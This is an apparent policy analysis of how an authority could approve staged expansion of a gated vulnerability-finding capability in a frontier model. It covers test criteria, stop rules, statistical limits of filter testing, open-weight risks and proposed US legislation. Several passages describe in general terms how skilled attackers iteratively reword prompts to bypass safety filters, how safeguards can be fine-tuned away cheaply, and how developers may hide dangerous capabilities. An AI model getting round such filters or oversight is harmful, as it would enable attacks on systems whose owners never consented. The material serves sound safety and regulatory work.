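In a hypothetical case, a developer has a model that can find flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them. Classifiers block this capability for the public, but 100 vetted organisations can use it to test their own systems. The developer wants to extend access to 10,000 organisations and asks the authority to approve the whole expansion in advance.

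The plan allows only the number of organisations to change. The weights, the tools and the limit of 50 million tokens per task stay fixed. Each organisation registers the systems it owns or has written permission to test. The classifiers block attacks on any other system, along with password theft and software that spreads by itself.

| Stage | Organisations | Minimum length | What the developer must show before the next stage |
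|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 6 weeks | Complete logs, with every alert investigated |
| 2 | 1,000 | 6 weeks | The same, plus a new expert attack on the filters |
| 3 | 3,000 | 6 weeks | The same, plus a second rollback drill |
| 4 | 10,000 | Until the approval expires after a year | Monthly reports to the authority |

Before stage 1, independent testers check six criteria:

| What they test | Criterion |
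|---|---|
| The model's ability with safeguards off | No higher than the level the authority has assessed |
| 3,000 prohibited requests that the developer has never seen | None gets through |
| Ordinary defensive work | The filters block no more than 2% of requests |
| 300 false applications for access | None succeeds |
| Four weeks of attacks on the filters by experts | No technique works on more than one kind of prohibited task |
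| Rollback drill | Access returns to the original 100 organisations within 15 minutes |

The stop rule depends on how serious the event is. The developer must return to the previous stage within an hour if it learns that:

- someone has used the model to break into a system without the owner's consent
- a technique can bypass the filters on several kinds of task
- the logs have failed for more than a day.

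If more than one organisation in 1,000 loses control of an account during a stage, the developer may keep its existing users but must stop adding new ones. In all these cases, only the authority can restart the expansion.

The simpler rule of stopping at the first stolen account would not work at the larger scale. If each organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of an account, 100 organisations have about a 10% chance of at least one case in a year. With 10,000 organisations, the developer should expect ten cases a year. Either account security has to become about 100 times better, or the authority has to accept some stolen accounts and require the developer to catch them quickly. The authority should make that choice when it approves the plan, because otherwise the developer will make it during the first incident.

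The timetable is also a weakness, because the first three stages take at least 18 weeks and Anthropic released two successors to Fable 5 within five months. A successor's new weights would make the tests of the model's ability out of date partway through the plan. The authority could let a successor that met the same criteria start at the current stage, since the evidence about vetting and account security does not depend on the weights.

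### What 3,000 clean trials prove

The figure of 3,000 comes from the *rule of three*. If a filter lets through a share *p* of prohibited requests, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 trials and no failures, the upper bound is about 0.1%.

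That bound is much less reassuring for 10,000 organisations than for 100. If each organisation sends one prohibited request a day, by mistake or otherwise, a filter that fails at the bounded rate would let through one request every ten days with 100 organisations and ten a day with 10,000. To keep the bound at one leak every ten days for 10,000 organisations, testers would need 300,000 clean trials.

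A filter that meets the limit could also fail the test. With a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of passing. The authority could instead allow one failure in about 4,750 trials, which gives the same bound of 0.1%. It would have to choose between the two tests in advance, because a developer that could extend a failed test would have a second chance to pass.

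Attackers who adapt break the assumptions behind this rule, which holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the requests the filter will face later. If testers produce 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 basic ideas, they may have little more than 30 independent trials, which would raise the bound to about 10%.

Even 3,000 truly different prompts would not solve the problem, because attackers do not choose their requests at random. They learn from each refusal, change the wording and try again. Once a wording works, they can reuse it and share it. A filter that fails once in a million ordinary requests may fail nearly every time for anyone who uses that wording.

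The plan therefore includes four weeks of attacks by experts. These attacks measure how much effort a bypass takes, but they don't produce a failure rate, and the result goes out of date as attackers improve. The tests of Fable 5 showed that experts can bypass filters within hours even when those filters catch nearly every standard attack. The rule of three is useful for accidental and unskilled misuse, but for skilled attackers the authority should consider how long it takes to find a bypass and how quickly the developer can close it.

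### Gated, added and undetected capabilities

All the elements can work for a gated capability like the one in the plan. Fewer work for an added capability, and very few for an undetected one:

| Element | Gated | Added | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Covers weights, safeguards and user groups | Must also cover tools and computing limits | Shows which versions to retest after a discovery |
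| Tests with it on | Possible before release | Possible for additions that already exist | Only a general search |
| Permitted changes | More users, or looser filters within a range | Named tools and higher limits | None |
| Acceptance criteria | Tests of filters and vetting | A ceiling on dangerous abilities | Only for the quality of the search |
| Staged exposure | Tests the safeguards on real users | Shows how people use the addition | May bring the ability to light |
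| Monitoring | Looks for misuse | Looks for misuse and rising ability | The main protection |
| Rollback | Restore the filter | Remove the tool, though users keep new prompting methods | Block the whole subject or withdraw the model |
| Fresh approval | New weights or a serious jailbreak | An addition outside the list, or a score above the ceiling | The discovery itself |

For capabilities added after release, the approval's ceiling on what the model can do matters more than its list of permitted additions, because users can invent new prompting methods. If a new method pushes the model above the ceiling, the approval should lapse even if the developer has changed nothing.

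An authority cannot meaningfully approve an undetected capability, but it can require the developer to search for such capabilities, report what it finds and act within a set time. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers have a reason not to look if finding a dangerous property brings them under regulation. The heaviest penalties should therefore be for concealment, and a developer that reports promptly should face a restriction on the new capability without automatically losing the whole approval.

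The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that tests before release miss too much, so governments should decide which systems are too risky to develop at all. A bill described in Wilkins (2026), *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, would similarly require a federal permit for work on advanced AI. Intervening earlier would reduce reliance on tests, but officials would have to predict dangerous capabilities from the plans for a model, which is harder than finding them in a finished one.

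### Downloadable weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights activates every gated capability for everyone at once. The Centre for Future Generations says removing a model's safety mechanisms by fine-tuning can cost as little as $200. An identifier would cover the original file but not modified copies. The developer could not limit the first stage to a few users, see what they did, or take the model back.

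The authority's only useful decision would therefore come before publication. Testers would have to assume the model had no safeguards, fine-tune it for each dangerous task, and leave a buffer for tools and methods that appear later.

Publishing the weights of a model already on sale should count as a new activation. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that the bill would require a developer to publish a report on capabilities and risks when it deploys a substantially modified model, and that releasing weights counts as such a modification. An authority could go further and require the developer to offer the model from its own servers for some months before publishing the weights. The developer might then find misuse and missed capabilities in its logs while it could still intervene.

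Supporters of open weights can reply that this would hold back useful models because of a few bad users. Published weights also have safety advantages, since outside researchers can examine them without permission and no company or government can suddenly withdraw a model that a hospital depends on. These are good reasons to publish models whose worst abilities are well below the dangerous level. A mistake with a model closer to that level would be permanent, so the authority should demand a wider margin than for a hosted model with the same scores.

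An activation approval should set security requirements for every site that holds or serves the model, because someone who steals a hosted model can make it available for download. *Certified Safe* would let the regulator set such requirements.

### Approving the model or the company

The case for approving each model rests partly on the history of drugs. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The medicine killed more than 100 people, and a 1938 law required makers to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before sale. *Certified Safe* compares frontier AI with the drug industry of that time. It adds that a firm that will need approval for its next model has a strong reason not to cheat on the current one.

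Approval has also failed in aviation. *Certified Safe* recounts how Boeing persuaded the FAA in 2014 to waive a requirement for the 737 MAX and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. By the proposal's own account, regulators do not yet know how to write a complete list of requirements for a frontier model, or how to show that a model meets each one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would focus regulation on the company, and they compare AI with banking. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A hosted AI model is more like the bank's product, because the developer can change it at any time.

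One proposal is that the rules might apply to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year developing advanced AI, since spending is easier to track than a model's properties. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it would almost certainly have fallen below the training-compute threshold in a 2024 California bill.

The banking comparison is persuasive for later activation because the developer's procedures determine what happens after the tests. But a spending threshold would miss a small firm that removes the safeguards from downloaded weights, and a well-run company can still misjudge a particular capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements might apply to particular models. An activation approval would therefore need both an assessment of the company's procedures and a separate finding on each dangerous capability.

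American policy has recently moved towards oversight of companies. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, licensed organisations would assess the largest developers' governance, monitoring and safety frameworks.

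### Capture, delay and arbitrary decisions

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a power to vet models will probably lead to regulatory capture, political punishment of disfavoured companies and legal uncertainty. It cites the suspension of Fable 5 under export controls, which surprised the industry. The institute opposes FDA-style approval but concedes that a process set up by Congress would be more predictable, because officials would have to publish their reasons and companies could appeal.

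Approving a plan in advance addresses much of the objection that decisions would be arbitrary, because the developer knows the criteria and the stop rule before it starts. Supporters of stronger oversight also want criteria to be known in advance. In a letter from the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand (2026), Democratic senators call for clear standards in law for evaluating frontier models.

Such a plan does less to reduce delay. Each stage keeps a useful tool from organisations that need to defend themselves, while attackers may find a similar one elsewhere. An authority should therefore shorten the stages if comparable tools become widely available.

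Private auditors are also at risk of capture, since the developer may choose and pay them. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would have a government watchdog report every year on whether auditors remained independent of the AI industry.

Regulators could instead skip approval and rely on monitoring and liability. A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful with every activation, including those no regulator has thought of, and harmless features reach users without delay. This works best for harms that are fairly common and easy to trace, and badly if the damage exceeds what the company can pay or investigators cannot prove which model helped an attacker. After a catastrophe, compensation would also come too late for many victims.

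Liability and approval can work together. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that combines a duty of care for AI companies with a government power to block unsafe models. Compliance with an approved plan could count in a developer's favour in court, but it should not give complete protection, because the developer would then have little financial reason to act on a danger the plan had overlooked.

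### Who may authorise activation

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is cautious about new regulation and prefers existing laws for each industry. He asks who would set the criteria for proposed tests of models used inside AI companies, and who would decide whether a model was safe enough. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups answer that the government must set binding standards and independent evaluators must examine models before companies use them internally or release them.

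Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by early December:

| Proposal | Who tests | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A federal regulator, which must approve first |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The developer, if it meets government standards and the Commerce Secretary does not block the release |
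| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The developer, unless the government blocks the model |

Officials' power to block works less well for later activations than for new models, because they may not know that a developer is about to loosen a filter. But if they had to approve every change to a setting, they would soon have too many to examine properly.

Under a reasonable compromise, the authority would approve the plan, the criteria and the stop rule, and testers the developer did not choose would measure the results. The developer could activate each stage once the results met the criteria. Either side could stop the expansion, but only the authority could restart it. The developer would never need permission to tighten a safeguard.

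The plan must also specify what happens if the authority does not respond in time. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962 after thalidomide had caused birth defects. For a dangerous AI capability, it would be safer to keep the product at its current stage until the authority answers. The authority should then have to publish its response times, so that companies and legislators can see how much delay it causes.
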